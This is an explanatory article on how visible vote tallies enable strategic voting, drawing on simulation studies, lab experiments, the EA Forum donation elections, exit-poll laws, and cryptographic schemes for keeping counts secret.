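- The Black rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. A is certain to be safe if more than half of all voters prefer A to both members of every pair of rivals, because no group can then create even one false defeat. This condition protects A under every rule that elects the Condorcet winner. The Copeland and Slater rules belong to the same family, although with three or four candidates their thresholds can depend on how they break ties.

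The Borda count's resistance to manipulation falls fastest as candidates are added, because each new candidate lets a manipulator lower the leader by another point relative to the challenger. With ten candidates, nearly three quarters of voters would need to share one ranking before the rule was safe from manipulation.

### Tests on films and elections

The model is so simple that its thresholds would be of little use if they didn't match real preferences. Durand tested them on two collections of rankings with three to 11 candidates: 2,243 sets of preferences derived from people's ratings of films on Netflix, and 162 American elections collected by FairVote. Durand made several versions of each set by breaking ties at random, which produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles.

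No group could manipulate IRV in 95.87% of the Netflix profiles and 96.30% of the FairVote profiles. Other rules did much worse on the films. Nokia, whose Bell Labs employs Durand, summarised an earlier round of these tests:

| Rule | Manipulable Netflix elections |
|---|---|
| IRV and its close variants | Under 5% |
| Two-round runoff | Over 40% |
| Plurality | Over 80% |
| The most vulnerable rules | Close to 100% |

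The runoff was the best rule outside the IRV family, but its average looks better than it otherwise would because the three-candidate elections, where it is identical to IRV, are included. In the 2026 tests, Durand found that the runoff became more manipulable than the maximin family at seven or eight candidates. In the model, this happens at nine. IRV's manipulability rate stayed below 12% for every number of candidates, whereas under impartial culture it would be about 50% with five. The difference shows how much even a modest favourite reduces manipulability.

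Manipulation rates also stayed similar within families. In elections with at least five candidates, they differed by less than half a percentage point within the maximin and Baldwin families, apart from some uncertainty about Dodgson. The rules ranked in much the same order for films and elections, although the FairVote elections were considerably less manipulable overall.

The FairVote figures need more caution. Many of those voters ranked only some of the candidates, and Durand filled in the rest of their rankings at random. The ballots also come from IRV elections, which makes them a less reliable guide to other rules. The Netflix rankings are complete and don't come from an election, but people don't choose films as they choose politicians. The rules come out in the same order in both sources, which is reassuring because the sources are so different, but neither gives a rate that applies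 directly to a club or a city.

Green-Armytage had reached similar conclusions several years earlier using eight voting rules and three kinds of data. The first was impartial culture. The second placed voters and candidates at random in a space of political issues and assumed that voters prefer the nearest candidate. The third was a set of 21,474 responses from 1968 to 2008 to the American National Election Studies, which asked people to rate politicians from 0 to 100.

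IRV was again the least vulnerable rule. Voters most often had reason to desert their favorite under plurality, but under most assumptions plurality was less vulnerable overall than the Borda count, Coombs, approval voting and range voting. In each round, Coombs removes the candidate with the most last-place rankings. Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, and range voting lets them score each one. All four of these rules reward burying or its equivalent, which plurality doesn't.

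Green-Armytage's result for Coombs also helps explain a failure of Durand's model. The model gives Coombs a threshold only slightly above plurality's, but in the Netflix data Coombs was consistently more manipulable than the model predicted. Durand suggests that the model is unrealistic because it ranks A last as often as most other candidates, when a popular candidate should be ranked last less often. The model is therefore a better guide to rules that depend on the top of the ballot or on head-to-head comparisons.

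### How many extra ballots losing candidates needed

*Simpler Than You Think* instead measures how many new ballots it would have taken to change a result. It covers the 106 single-winner contests in New York City and Alaska, plus four multi-seat elections in Portland, Oregon, in 2024.

Average margins of victory fell by 9.2 percentage points (31%) in New York and 11.4 points (42%) in Alaska after both adopted ranked ballots. These figures imply that margins still averaged about 20 and 16 points afterwards. If two candidates remain and one leads by 20 points, the other needs about 20 new ballots for every 100 in the last round to catch up. The study doesn't claim that ranked ballots caused the change, because other things also changed between the elections.

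These margins don't show how many existing voters would have had to vote strategically. Those voters would have had to change an earlier elimination, which can be impossible or can take far fewer votes than the final margin.

The researchers also tested whether exhausted ballots, which rank none of the candidates still in the count, affected the outcome. They completed these ballots using several models of what the voters might have preferred. In 107 of the 110 elections, completing the ballots was very unlikely to change the outcome.

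New York's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary shows why close contests can be exceptions. In the last round, Eric Adams had 404,513 votes and Kathryn Garcia had 397,316, while 140,202 ballots were inactive. Garcia trailed by 7,197 votes and would have won if all the inactive ballots had ranked both finalists and at least 73,700 of them (52.6%) had ranked her above Adams.

The first count in that primary would also have misled anyone looking for the strongest challenger. Maya Wiley was second with 201,127 first-place votes to Garcia's 184,463, but Garcia overtook her after transfers. The order of elimination is usually more reliable. In 104 of the 106 single-winner contests, it matched how close the candidates were to winning, among those who could have won with additional ballots equal to less than 20% of the votes cast. Someone watching an IRV count would therefore do better to follow the later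 rounds than the first-place totals.

### From opportunities to successes

A simulation counts an election as manipulable if some group of voters could change the result by casting different ballots. This assumes that the group knows everyone's preferences, that all its members cooperate and that nobody else responds. Pritchard and Wilson say that their analysis ignores counterthreats. The rates are therefore upper bounds on how often such a group would succeed in the same elections.

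De Panafieu and colleagues recommend reading the simulation results as a measure of sincere voters' regret after an election. That makes sense for a large public election, where half the electorate can't secretly agree on a plan. A small club with a live tally is closer to the simulations' assumptions, because its members can see the gap in votes and may know one another's second choices.

Durand's model gives a sense of how much cooperation matters. With three candidates under plurality, A leads B by a share θ of the electorate, and the possible deserters are the (1 − θ)/6 who rank C > B > A. If θ is 10%, two thirds of them must switch to close the gap, much as the 100-voter example takes nine out of 13. The less they cooperate, the smaller the lead that keeps A safe:

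| Share of possible deserters who switch | Lead above which A is safe |
|---|---|
| All | 1/7, or 14.3% |
| Half | 1/13, or 7.7% |
| A quarter | 1/25, or 4% |

How other voters reply matters even more. In this model, equal numbers of voters rank C > A > B and C > B > A. If both groups switch from C to their second choices at the same rate, A and B gain equally and B never catches up with A.

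## What voters do when they can see the count

Nobody can calculate how many voters will act on a visible gap in the tally, or how many others will respond to them. Researchers have studied both questions in laboratories, where they assign the voters' preferences and so know which ballots are insincere, and in real elections, where they have to infer which ones are.

### Split majorities in the laboratory

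In *An experiment on coordination in multi-candidate elections*, Forsythe, Myerson, Rietz and colleagues (1993) put a majority in much the same position as New York's liberals in 1970. More than half the voters, but fewer than two thirds, were divided between two similar candidates, and the rest supported a third. The experimenters paid each subject according to who won, and everyone knew the distribution of preferences.

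If the majority splits evenly, each of its candidates gets less than a third of the votes, while the minority's candidate gets more than a third and wins. The winner is then a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose head to head against every rival.

Some of the elections followed a non-binding poll. According to the study's 1991 working paper, polls significantly reduced how often the Condorcet loser won. After a poll, the winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on both the poll and the ballot. The order of the names did not affect anyone's payment, but it gave the majority an obvious candidate to unite behind. When the same group voted repeatedly, earlier results also helped the majority unite, and with polls the two majority candidates often alternated as winners.

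Rietz, in *Three-way Experimental Election Results*, attributes the coordination to voters' beliefs about which candidates could be in a close race. If majority voters think one of their candidates, O, is strong and the other, G, is weak, they all choose O. The whole group is then making Myerson and Weber's pivot calculation at once. After each election, the experimenters announced the votes, the winner and the payments, so each result could serve as a poll for the next election.

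Polls didn't guarantee coordination. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996), a later experiment, compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count, with and without polls. Even with polls, Condorcet losers occasionally won under all three rules. Plurality elections tended to become two-candidate contests, a pattern known as Duverger's law, while approval voting and the Borda count often produced close three-way races. By the end of a series of elections, most votes within a group fitted a single voting equilibrium, but different groups settled on different ones.

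Endersby and Shaw (2009), in *Strategic Voting in Plurality Elections*, saw the same narrowing when they assigned people preferences and gave them two polls before the vote. People voted sincerely when there were two candidates, but when there were three or more, tactical votes quickly reduced the field to two.

Deserters have an easier task in the split-majority experiments than in the 100-voter example. In the experiments, everyone outside the majority already votes for the leader, so the leader has no reserve of voters who might switch to it in response. In the 100-voter example, 15 of C's supporters might switch to A.

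### Deserters, sincere voters and followers of the leader

Tal, Meir and Gal studied voters one at a time, which makes it possible to see whether each person behaves consistently. *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2018) describes the data, which come from 595 people who each played up to 20 rounds of plurality voting. In every round, a subject received new preferences among three candidates, saw a noisy poll and voted once. Subjects earned 10 cents if their favourite won, 5 cents if their second choice won and nothing if their last choice won. A computer drew the other votes at random, using the poll shares as probabilities.

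With these payments, deserting could be worthwhile only if the favourite was last in the poll. Tal, Meir and Gal identified three types of voter:

| Type | Behaviour | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Always votes for the favourite | 10–15% |
| Compromising | Often deserts a favourite who is last in the poll | 40% |
| Leader-biased | Does the same, and also often votes for a second choice who leads the poll | 50% |

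The leader-biased half is surprising, because someone who votes for the leader when their favourite is in second place gives up a chance at 10 cents to add to a lead that was probably already large enough to win. Between 5% and 10% of subjects also voted more than once for a candidate when they preferred another who was higher in the poll.

This mixture would be bad news for B in the 100-voter example. Suppose that 10% of each group are sincere, 40% are compromising and 50% are leader-biased, and that each type always follows its rule. The 40–32–28 tally then has these average effects:

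| Real preference | Who switches | Votes after switching |
|---|---|---|
| 40 voters, A > B > C | Nobody | A 40 |
| 32 voters, B > A > C | The leader-biased half, to A | A 16, B 16 |
| 15 voters, C > A > B | All but the sincere, to A | A 13.5, C 1.5 |
| 13 voters, C > B > A | All but the sincere, to B | B 11.7, C 1.3 |

A wins by 69.5 votes to 27.7. Even if the leader-biased voters behaved like the compromising ones, A would win by 53.5 to 43.7, because C's supporters split between A and B. The subjects in these experiments couldn't talk to anyone or organise a group, so a club whose members can do both might behave differently. But B's side can't assume that only its own sympathisers will switch votes in response to the tally.

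### How people seem to weigh a poll

Theories of strategic voting can make very different predictions from the same poll. Fairstein and colleagues illustrate this with a voter who values five candidates at 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. In the poll, those candidates have 25, 70, 20, 100 and 80 votes.

| How the voter decides | Vote |
|---|---|
| Takes the poll as exact and sees that one vote can't change the winner | First choice |
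| Picks the better of the top two in the poll | Fourth choice |
| Allows each total to be wrong by up to 8% of the electorate, and avoids dominated votes | Second choice |
| Maximises expected utility as if there were 8 voters | Second choice |
| Maximises expected utility as if there were 10,000 voters | Fourth choice |

In *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of theory fits people's votes best. They collected more than 14,000 decisions from 520 people, who each voted in up to 36 rounds. They also used data from Tal, Meir and Gal, and from Tyszler and Schram's *Information and Strategic Voting*, in which 144 subjects played against other people. They judged each theory by how well it predicted votes they hadn't used to fit it.

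Their own formula did better than the other voting theories and came close to general machine-learning methods. For each candidate, it combines the voter's utility *u* with an "attainability" score *t*, which depends on the candidate's poll share *s* and the number of candidates *m*:

*t* = ½ + (1/π) × arctan[β(*s* − 1/*m*)]

The voter chooses the candidate with the highest value of *u*^α × *t*^(2 − α), after a tiny adjustment for utilities of zero. She always votes for her favourite if α is 2 and for the leader if α is 0. A higher β makes small differences in the poll matter more to her.

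Take α = 1, which simply multiplies utility by attainability, and suppose that voters value their first choice at 10, their second at 6 and their last at 0. In the 100-voter example, the formula gives these scores:

| Voter | With β = 5 | With β = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| C > B > A | C 4.2, B 2.9: votes for C | C 0.6, B 1.2: votes for B |
| B > A > C | B 4.8, A 3.6: votes for B | B 2.0, A 5.7: votes for A |

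C's supporters who switch to B and B's supporters who switch to A show the same sensitivity to the poll. A voter who worked out the chances of a tie would treat the two cases differently, since B is the candidate best placed to beat A. Fairstein and colleagues conclude that people judge each candidate separately, using simple substitutes for probabilities.

### Evidence from real electorates

Meffert and colleagues (2011) warn that laboratory elections are hard to generalise from because they use abstract settings and pay participants according to the result. In a real election, voters have loyalties, may distrust the figures, and usually have a far smaller chance of changing the outcome.

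In a randomised experiment in Canada, André Blais and colleagues gave some voters information about how strong the parties were and found no effect on strategic voting (*Information on Party Strength and Strategic Voting*, 2018). This suggests that publishing figures won't automatically lead a bloc of voters to desert their favourite. It doesn't show that voters ignore the state of the race, since some may have known it already and only those whose favourite was trailing had a reason to switch.

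Voters in some French overseas territories had much more decisive information. Before a change in the law, they voted after exit polls had made the result in mainland France public. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Rebecca Morton and colleagues, 2015) used the change to estimate that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who still voted were also more likely to choose the expected winner, which is known as bandwagon voting.

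The national result was practically settled by then, so these voters had little chance to overturn it. Their behaviour resembles the leader bias in the laboratory more than the desertion B needs. It also suggests that people who see the count may decide voting is pointless, an effect the experiments couldn't detect because every subject had to vote. If this happens mainly among the challenger's supporters, the gap grows even if nobody changes their vote.

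Few voters in American primaries seem to openly desert their favourite, either. Fairstein and colleagues report that Abramson and colleagues found voting there consistent with expected-utility theory, but saw obvious strategic behaviour in only about 13% of voters, slightly more than the share who seemed to vote at random.

### The Effective Altruism Forum's donation elections

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people who look for the most effective ways to do good. Its users contribute to a shared fund and vote on which charities should receive it. In 2024 and 2025, the organisers combined ranked ballots with a public leaderboard and let voters revise their ballots as often as they liked until voting closed.

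The organisers also expressly allowed tactical voting. *Donation Election 2025* gives the example of a voter who thinks the charity in third place is much worse than the one in fourth, and who may put the fourth-placed charity first even if it isn't their favourite. When a reader asked in 2024 why this was allowed, the organisers answered that nobody could detect it. They did forbid voting from several accounts, and reserved the right to cancel votes if groups mobilised support by means other than persuasion. They also discouraged last-minute switching and kept the exact closing time secret.

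The count worked like IRV but stopped when three charities remained. Those three shared the money in proportion to their votes. The leaderboard appeared once 100 people had voted and showed the three expected winners. Readers could expand it to see how the count stood with four or more charities left.

Tremlett (2024) reports in *2024 Donation Election Results* that 485 people voted. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, finished first, followed by the EA Animal Welfare Fund and the Shrimp Welfare Project. The Against Malaria Foundation, which provides mosquito nets, was the last charity eliminated, and its ballots passed to the winners: 27 to Rethink Priorities, 11 to the Animal Welfare Fund and 10 to the Shrimp Welfare Project.

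Tremlett gives the payouts and says that 359 ballots remained at the end. Together, these figures imply final totals of 133, 116 and 110. Subtracting the transfers shows how the winners stood before the last elimination:

| Charity | First places | Four charities left | Three charities left | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 106 | 133 | $9,484 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 105 | 116 | $8,271 |
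| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 100 | 110 | $7,844 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 44 | Between 48 and 100 | Out | None |

The Against Malaria Foundation had the 48 votes that it passed on, plus any ballots that listed none of the winners. It can't have had more than the Shrimp Welfare Project's 100, or it would have stayed in.

The totals depend heavily on when the count stops. Rethink Priorities led the Animal Welfare Fund by one vote with four charities left and by 17 with three left. If the organisers had continued until one charity remained, the Animal Welfare Fund would have won. A reader who recounted the rankings found that majorities of 50.3% and 50.9% preferred the Shrimp Welfare Project, which finished third, to each of the other two winners.

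### Why lending votes was costly

With four charities left, each ballot counts for whichever of the four its voter ranks highest. Voters who prefer the fourth-placed charity to the third, but whose ballots don't count for the fourth, must therefore be supporting one of the top two. To get the fourth charity in by changing this last elimination, some of these voters have to rank it above their favourite of the four.

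In a winner-take-all election, supporters of a safe leader can spare any votes beyond the number needed to win. In the donation election, each vote also brings money. The 2024 payouts came to $25,599, or about $71 for each of the 359 ballots. When a voter lends a ballot to the fourth charity and the plan succeeds, the ballot and its $71 stay there. The ballot returns to the voter's real favourite, at no loss, if the fourth charity is eliminated anyway.

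The favourite also loses the transfers it would have received from the fourth charity. For Rethink Priorities, these transfers came to 27 votes, a fifth of its final total. A voter who strongly preferred the Against Malaria Foundation to the Shrimp Welfare Project might still have thought this worthwhile, because success would have taken away the Shrimp Welfare Project's entire payout.

But the winners had few votes to spare. Rethink Priorities' supporters could lend at most five votes and still keep it ahead of the Shrimp Welfare Project, by 101 to 100. The Animal Welfare Fund's supporters could lend at most four. These nine votes would have been enough only if the Against Malaria Foundation already had at least 92. If supporters had lent more, one of their favourites could have fallen into last place or tied for it. Someone who looked only at the three-charity leaderboard would have thought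 Rethink Priorities much safer, because there it led the Shrimp Welfare Project by 23 votes instead of six.

### What the donation voters did with the leaderboard

Some voters understood the tactic. In the 2024 *donation election discussion thread*, the user OscarD wrote that it made sense for voters to switch if their first choice was in first or second place and another charity they liked was fourth or fifth. OscarD wasn't in that position and thought the live tally added excitement but little information. Another voter moved Pause AI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, to first place on their ballot after listening to the charities' appeals. They hadn't thought about it for long because the vote wasn't deciding anything, but planned to reconsider if that changed.

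Others misunderstood how the votes were counted. Tyler Johnston ranked his own small organisation first, partly because he expected voters to undervalue it, but felt uneasy about doing so. After another user explained that lower choices matter only once higher ones have been eliminated, he revised his ballot.

Many voters in 2024 didn't use their ballots fully. Of the 485 voters, 126 (26%) listed none of the three winners. At most 52 of these ballots can have been counting for the Against Malaria Foundation at the last elimination, so at least 74 listed only charities that had already been eliminated. That is more than the largest possible gap between the Against Malaria Foundation and the Shrimp Welfare Project. If those 74 voters had added the Against Malaria Foundation to the end of their lists, it would have been among the winners, and adding it couldn't have hurt any charity they had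 already listed.

Some of them may have had no opinion about the finalists. OscarD suggested that others had voted once at the start and never come back to see which charities still had a chance. Checking would have been a much simpler way to use the tally than lending votes.

In the 2025 donation election, 314 people voted. The Animal Welfare Fund received $6,693.75, while the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation received $4,259.66 each. One voter in that year's *donation election discussion thread 1* chose several small health charities and the Humane League, an animal welfare group. He expected the health charities to be eliminated and his vote, if it counted at all, to help an animal charity. He was happy with that and saw no need to leave his favourites off his ballot, since his vote would transfer once they were eliminated.

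These comments come from people who chose to explain themselves in public, so they can't show how common tactical voting was. The ballots can't show it either, because the Forum recorded only each voter's last one, as Tremlett notes.

### Comparing first and final ballots

An organiser who wants to know whether voters exploited a tally has to save every version of each ballot, with the time of each change. The changes can then be sorted by whether they could have served a tactical purpose. With A leading B in the 100-voter example, four changes to a ranked ballot are especially informative:

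| First ballot | Final ballot | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| C > B > A | B > C > A | Deserting C, or persuasion by B's supporters |
| C > A > B | A > C > B | Deserting C to protect A, persuasion, or a bandwagon |
| B > A > C | A > B > C | Persuasion or a bandwagon, since it only hurts the voter's original favourite |
| B > A > C | B > C > A | Burying A, or a real change of mind about A or C |

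The last change, in which B supporters move C above A, is the most suspicious under the Borda count or maximin. An argument in favour of B gives them no reason to make it. If many of them do so just as the gap narrows, and nobody has said anything new about A or C, burying is the likely explanation. Under IRV, the same change gains them nothing, so it would suggest confusion about the rules or a sincere change of mind.

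Deserting is harder to tell from persuasion, because both can move B from second place to first. If a persuasive article makes people switch, the changes should follow its publication and occur whether or not those voters' old favourite still has a chance. Deserters should mainly leave candidates who are out of contention for candidates who are close to winning. Bandwagon voters switch to the leader, even when their own favourite is a strong second.

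Voters also change their ballots for reasons unrelated to the race. Early in the 2024 donation election, a fault in the voting page hid candidates at random, so each voter saw only 30. After fixing it, the organisers asked people who had already voted to consider voting again. A comparison of first and final ballots would have included those corrections along with any strategic changes.

### Recounting without the late changes

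The organiser can also restore each ballot to an earlier version and count again. Suppose nine of the 13 voters who rank C > B > A switch to B in the last hour of a plurality vote, and B wins 41 to 40. If the organiser undoes those changes, A wins 40 to 32. The late changes therefore decided the result, but the organiser can't tell from the recount whether the nine voted strategically or were persuaded by a speech.

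An unchanged winner doesn't rule out manipulation either. If all 13 switch to B and six of the 15 who rank C > A > B respond by switching to A, A wins by 46 to 45. A still wins if the organiser undoes every change, but B wins by 45 to 40 if the organiser undoes only the six responses. The 13 would therefore have changed the winner if the six hadn't responded. To detect this, the organiser has to undo the changes group by group.

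Late first ballots need different treatment, because they have no earlier version. If all 32 of B's supporters vote sincerely in the last hour, a recount that leaves out that hour's ballots removes B's entire vote. B would rise suddenly on the leaderboard even though nobody had changed a ballot. Get-out-the-vote campaigns can have the same effect, a concern one user raised about the 2024 donation election.

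### Comparing votes with stated preferences

A survey can reveal insincere votes even when voters never revise a ballot. The organiser asks people to rank the candidates before any tally appears, then compares their answers with the votes. If the survey gives first choices of 40, 32 and 28 in the 100-voter example and the plurality vote is 40, 45 and 15, at least 13 people have voted for someone other than their stated favourite. There may be more, because switches in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Matching each answer to its ballot avoids that problem but makes it harder to keep the vote secret.

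People can still change their minds between the survey and the vote. They may also misreport their preferences to influence other voters if they expect the organiser to publish the answers. Without a survey, researchers have to infer preferences from the results, as Myatt did for the 1997 British election.

These comparisons all find insincere ballots, which are only part of strategic voting. *Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kei Kawai and Yasutora Watanabe, 2013), a study of a Japanese general election, distinguishes the two. It defines strategic voters as those who consider which close races their vote might decide, and misaligned votes as those cast for someone other than the voter's favourite. It estimates that 63% to 85% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters cast misaligned votes.

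The two figures differ so much because strategic reasoning usually leads to a sincere vote. If all 100 voters in the example consider just the race between A and B, only C's 28 supporters have a reason to switch, so at most 28% of the votes are insincere even though every voter is strategic. A low rate of insincere voting in one election is therefore weak evidence that the same people would vote sincerely in another election where more of them favoured trailing candidates.

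## Running a vote so that the tally cannot be exploited

To change the winner, a group has to find out how far behind its candidate is, persuade enough people to change their ballots, and have them do it too late for others to respond. An organiser can make each of these steps harder, but every precaution has a drawback, and some can help the group the organiser wants to stop.

### Whether to show a count

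Hiding the count until voting closes removes the information the group needs. In the 100-voter example, the 13 voters who rank C > B > A wouldn't know that B is the candidate to back, or that nine of them are enough. They would also find it harder to rely on one another, because anyone could promise to switch to B and still vote for C without the others seeing it in the totals.

Hiding the count mainly hurts divided majorities. New York's liberals could have used an accurate count in 1970 to unite behind Ottinger, and in the laboratory elections, the majority's last choice won less often when there were polls. IRV solves part of this problem without a visible count. A candidate who would lose head to head to every rival can't win under IRV, because the winner has to beat another candidate in the last round. An organiser therefore gives up less by hiding the count under IRV than under plurality.

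A club that wants to keep plurality can hold one straw poll and then a secret vote, so that neither side can wait to see what the other does. In the 100-voter example, A still wins if all of C's supporters switch to their second choices after the poll. But if only the 13 who prefer B switch, B wins, and the 15 who prefer A can't see the switch as they could with a live count. Members can also lie in a straw poll, since it doesn't bind them.

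An organiser cannot stop members from asking one another how they voted. If B's supporters run a private poll and nobody else does, they know more than their opponents, which is worse than letting everyone see the count.

### Laws on early results and exit polls

Germany's *Federal Elections Act* (2024) prohibits publishing exit poll results before polling hours end, with a fine of up to €50,000. The Federal Returning Officer, who oversees national elections there, explains in *Exit poll* (2017) that the ban protects voters from being influenced in their choice. Pollsters may still question people leaving the polling station if they keep the results to themselves until 6 pm, so the figures can leak while others are still voting. During the 2009 national election, numbers very close to the first official exit polls appeared on Twitter an hour before voting ended.

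The ban also does not cover postal votes. In September 2021, the polling institute forsa won a court case over surveys that included people who had already voted by post. The Federal Returning Officer announced an appeal in *2021 Bundestag Election* (2021), arguing that asking these people how they had voted and publishing the results before polls closed broke the law. The higher court in Kassel rejected that view four days before the election. It held that the ban covers only votes cast at polling stations on election day. It also doubted that a survey mixing postal voters with people who hadn't voted yet was more than a forecast.

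In *Abfrage von Briefwahlverhalten vor dem Wahltag* (2023), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) reviewed the ruling and concluded that the constitution doesn't require a ban on such surveys, although parliament could pass one. It doubted that the surveys influence other voters much, because the published figures don't show which answers came from people who had already voted.

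Canada used to restrict real results as well as surveys. Until June 2014, the Government of Canada's *Canada Elections Act* (2003) prohibited people from publishing one district's results in another where polls were still open. Paul Bryan broke this rule in the 2000 election by posting the results from 32 districts in Atlantic Canada on a website. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban five to four in *R. v. Bryan* (2007). The majority wanted voters to have equal information, and noted that the ban lasted only two or three hours and that 70% of Canadians polled in 2005 thought this equality important. The dissenting judges called the ban an excessive response to a harm that the government hadn't proved.

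The government later dropped the rule. The Canadian Journalism Foundation said social networks were a key reason, because they had made the ban largely unenforceable. A narrower restriction was still in force in June 2026. Under the *Canada Elections Act* (2019), nobody may publish new survey results in a district on polling day until its polls close, but surveys already in circulation aren't affected.

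These laws limit what people may publish, but they don't prevent anyone from knowing the figures. An organiser who runs the whole vote can make sure there is no count to leak.

### Keeping the count secret

Cryptographers call a voting scheme fair if nobody can learn even a partial result before voting ends. A website that hides the totals from voters isn't fair in this sense, because whoever runs the database can read them. If voters can meet in one place, a locked ballot box that witnesses open together is enough.

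Online, voters can seal their own ballots with a commit-and-reveal scheme:

1. Each voter combines a ballot with a long random number, runs both through a one-way function, and publishes the output, called a commitment.
2. After voting closes, the voter publishes the ballot and the number.
3. Anyone can run the function again and check that the output matches.

Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, so without the random number a snooper could try all six and see which one matched.

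As Li, Majumdar and Pournaras point out in *Send Message to the Future?* (2024), the drawback is that voters have to come back and reveal their ballots. Some will forget, and others may refuse. Ballots open one after another, so the reveal stage has its own running tally, during which voters can still withhold their ballots even though they can no longer change them.

Withholding a sincere vote can help the voter under IRV, though never under plurality. In the earlier example, the first-place totals for R, M and L are 37, 29 and 34, so M is eliminated first and R wins. Suppose L's 34 supporters, who like R least, wait until everyone else has revealed their ballots. If six of them then refuse to reveal theirs, L has only 28 votes and is eliminated instead. Those 28 ballots pass to M, who beats R by 57 to 37. The organiser can require a deposit that voters lose if they don't reveal, but this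 also punishes people who forget or lose their random number.

Trustees can open the ballots instead, so voters don't have to return. In Li and colleagues' system, each message is encrypted and its key is divided among several holders, a technique called secret sharing. Suppose any two holders should be able to recover the key. The key is then the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about it. Requiring more holders means using a more complicated curve.

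The organiser must choose how many trustees are needed to count the votes. With five trustees and a threshold of three, any three could collude to read the votes early or prevent the count by staying away. A threshold of five makes early reading much harder, but then a single trustee can block the result. Worse, that trustee can wait until the other four have published their shares, work out the result alone, and then decide whether to cooperate.

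Time-lock puzzles need no trustees. A computer can open one only by working through a long series of calculations that can't be run in parallel, so the puzzle keeps a ballot secret for a time that can be predicted only roughly. Li and colleagues used the Bitcoin network, which aims to produce a new block of transactions every ten minutes, as a stand-in for the most reliable clock of this kind. Over a week, it was off by more than two hours on average, usually because it ran fast. Their own system, tested with ten holders, opened messages 18 to 30 seconds from the set time, however long the wait. An organiser could allow for a two-hour error by setting the puzzle to open a day after voting closes, but that wouldn't stop someone with a much faster computer from opening it during the vote.

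In *Cicada*, Glaeser, Seres and colleagues (2024) apply such puzzles to votes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They report that existing blockchain voting systems either lack privacy or require at least two rounds, as commit-and-reveal does. In Cicada, voters act once. Anyone can add the puzzles without opening them, then solve a single puzzle that contains only the total. In *Building Cicada*, the investment firm a16z crypto, where some of the researchers work, calls the aim "running tally privacy".

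Adding ballots together works better for some counting rules than others. An early version of *Cicada* handled only yes-or-no votes. It could be extended to more candidates by running one such vote for each, but this is approval voting unless the system also checks that each person supports only one candidate. The Borda count also needs only each candidate's total. Instant-runoff voting (IRV) needs the rankings themselves, and ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

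Li and colleagues also simulated what could happen if some voters saw the other ballots early. They used data from four real elections with 266 to 36,655 voters, and the winner changed in all four. In the smallest, a Labour Party leadership election, 40 strategic voters were enough. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the simulation compares the final winner with the winner among the other voters alone, and adding 40 sincere ballots could sometimes change the result too.

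For a small club, who can see the database matters more than the choice of cryptography. A simple system with trustees whom all the candidates accept is better than an elaborate one that only the secretary understands.

### How much to show

If members want a live display anyway, the organiser can limit what it reveals. For the 100 voters under plurality, the options are:

| Display | What it tells B's side | What B's side still needs to know |
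|---|---|---|
| The leader | A is winning | Which challenger to back, and how many votes are needed |
| The order | B is in second place | How many votes are needed |
| The scores | Nine deserters are enough | Which of C's supporters prefer B to A |

If the display shows only the leader, a cautious person who hasn't voted yet has no reason to vote insincerely under most rules, but someone who has already voted and can still change their ballot can have one. A group can also use editable ballots to measure the gap. If the 13 switch from C to B one at a time, the display changes from A to B after the ninth switch, so they learn that they need exactly nine votes. They can then switch back and wait until the last hour.

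Making ballots final prevents this and stops anyone from switching their vote later. But it also gives people a reason to delay voting, and nobody can correct a mistake or respond to a good argument once they have voted. Editable ballots also let a member who votes under pressure change the ballot later in private.

A live count can also reveal individual votes. If B's total rises from 32 to 33 just after a colleague closes the voting page, others can easily guess that the colleague voted for B. Updating the count after every ten ballots makes this harder. But if the last update comes several hours before closing, voters who might respond to a later switch can't see it.

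The organiser must also decide what to publish after the vote. *Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) describes a tally-hiding system for ranked ballots, in which several talliers compute the result together and reveal nothing else. Its designers hope that full privacy will reduce coercion and encourage people to vote sincerely. *Kite* (2025), a system in which people delegate their votes, normally publishes percentages. It can publish only the winner when so few delegates take part that the totals might reveal each one's voting power.

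Tally-hiding is useful when the same people vote repeatedly, because they can use each published result as a poll for the next election. But the losers can't see how close they came, and have to trust the system instead of recounting the ballots themselves.

### When to close

If voters can edit their ballots and see a live count, the 13 can switch to B just before a fixed deadline, leaving the 15 who rank C > A > B no time to respond. A random closing time makes this unreliable. Suppose voting will end at a random moment in a known 24-hour period, and the 15 need two hours to notice a switch and respond. The 13 then succeed only if voting ends within two hours after they switch, so their chance is at most 2 in 24, or about 8%, no matter when they do it.

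The uncertain closing time can also shut out people who put off voting. The organiser should announce when the closing period begins and ask everyone to vote before then. Random closing also protects the 15 less if they are slow to check the page. If they took 12 hours to respond instead of two, the 13 would have a 50% chance of succeeding.

A secret deadline works only if the people who know it don't use it. In the 2025 donation election, those who knew the closing time promised not to vote after the previous evening. The organiser can check that they kept this promise by looking at the time recorded on each ballot, but that doesn't stop an insider from tipping off a friend. It's safer to let a computer pick the closing time at random and close the vote without telling anyone in advance.

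The organiser also mustn't choose the closing time in response to the count. Before the 2024 donation election, one organiser first proposed handling a tie by keeping voting open slightly longer. Another objected that letting the votes determine when to stop could bias the result, and the organisers later adopted random tie-breaking. The organiser should set the closing time and the tie-breaking method before voting starts.

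If the count is secret, a fixed deadline does little harm, because latecomers know no more than anyone else.

### Which counting rule to use

The counting rule determines what a group could do if it learned the tally anyway. IRV resists manipulation by groups best in Durand's tests, but Durand notes that it is not monotonic, which means that moving the winner up on some ballots, and changing nothing else, can make that candidate lose.

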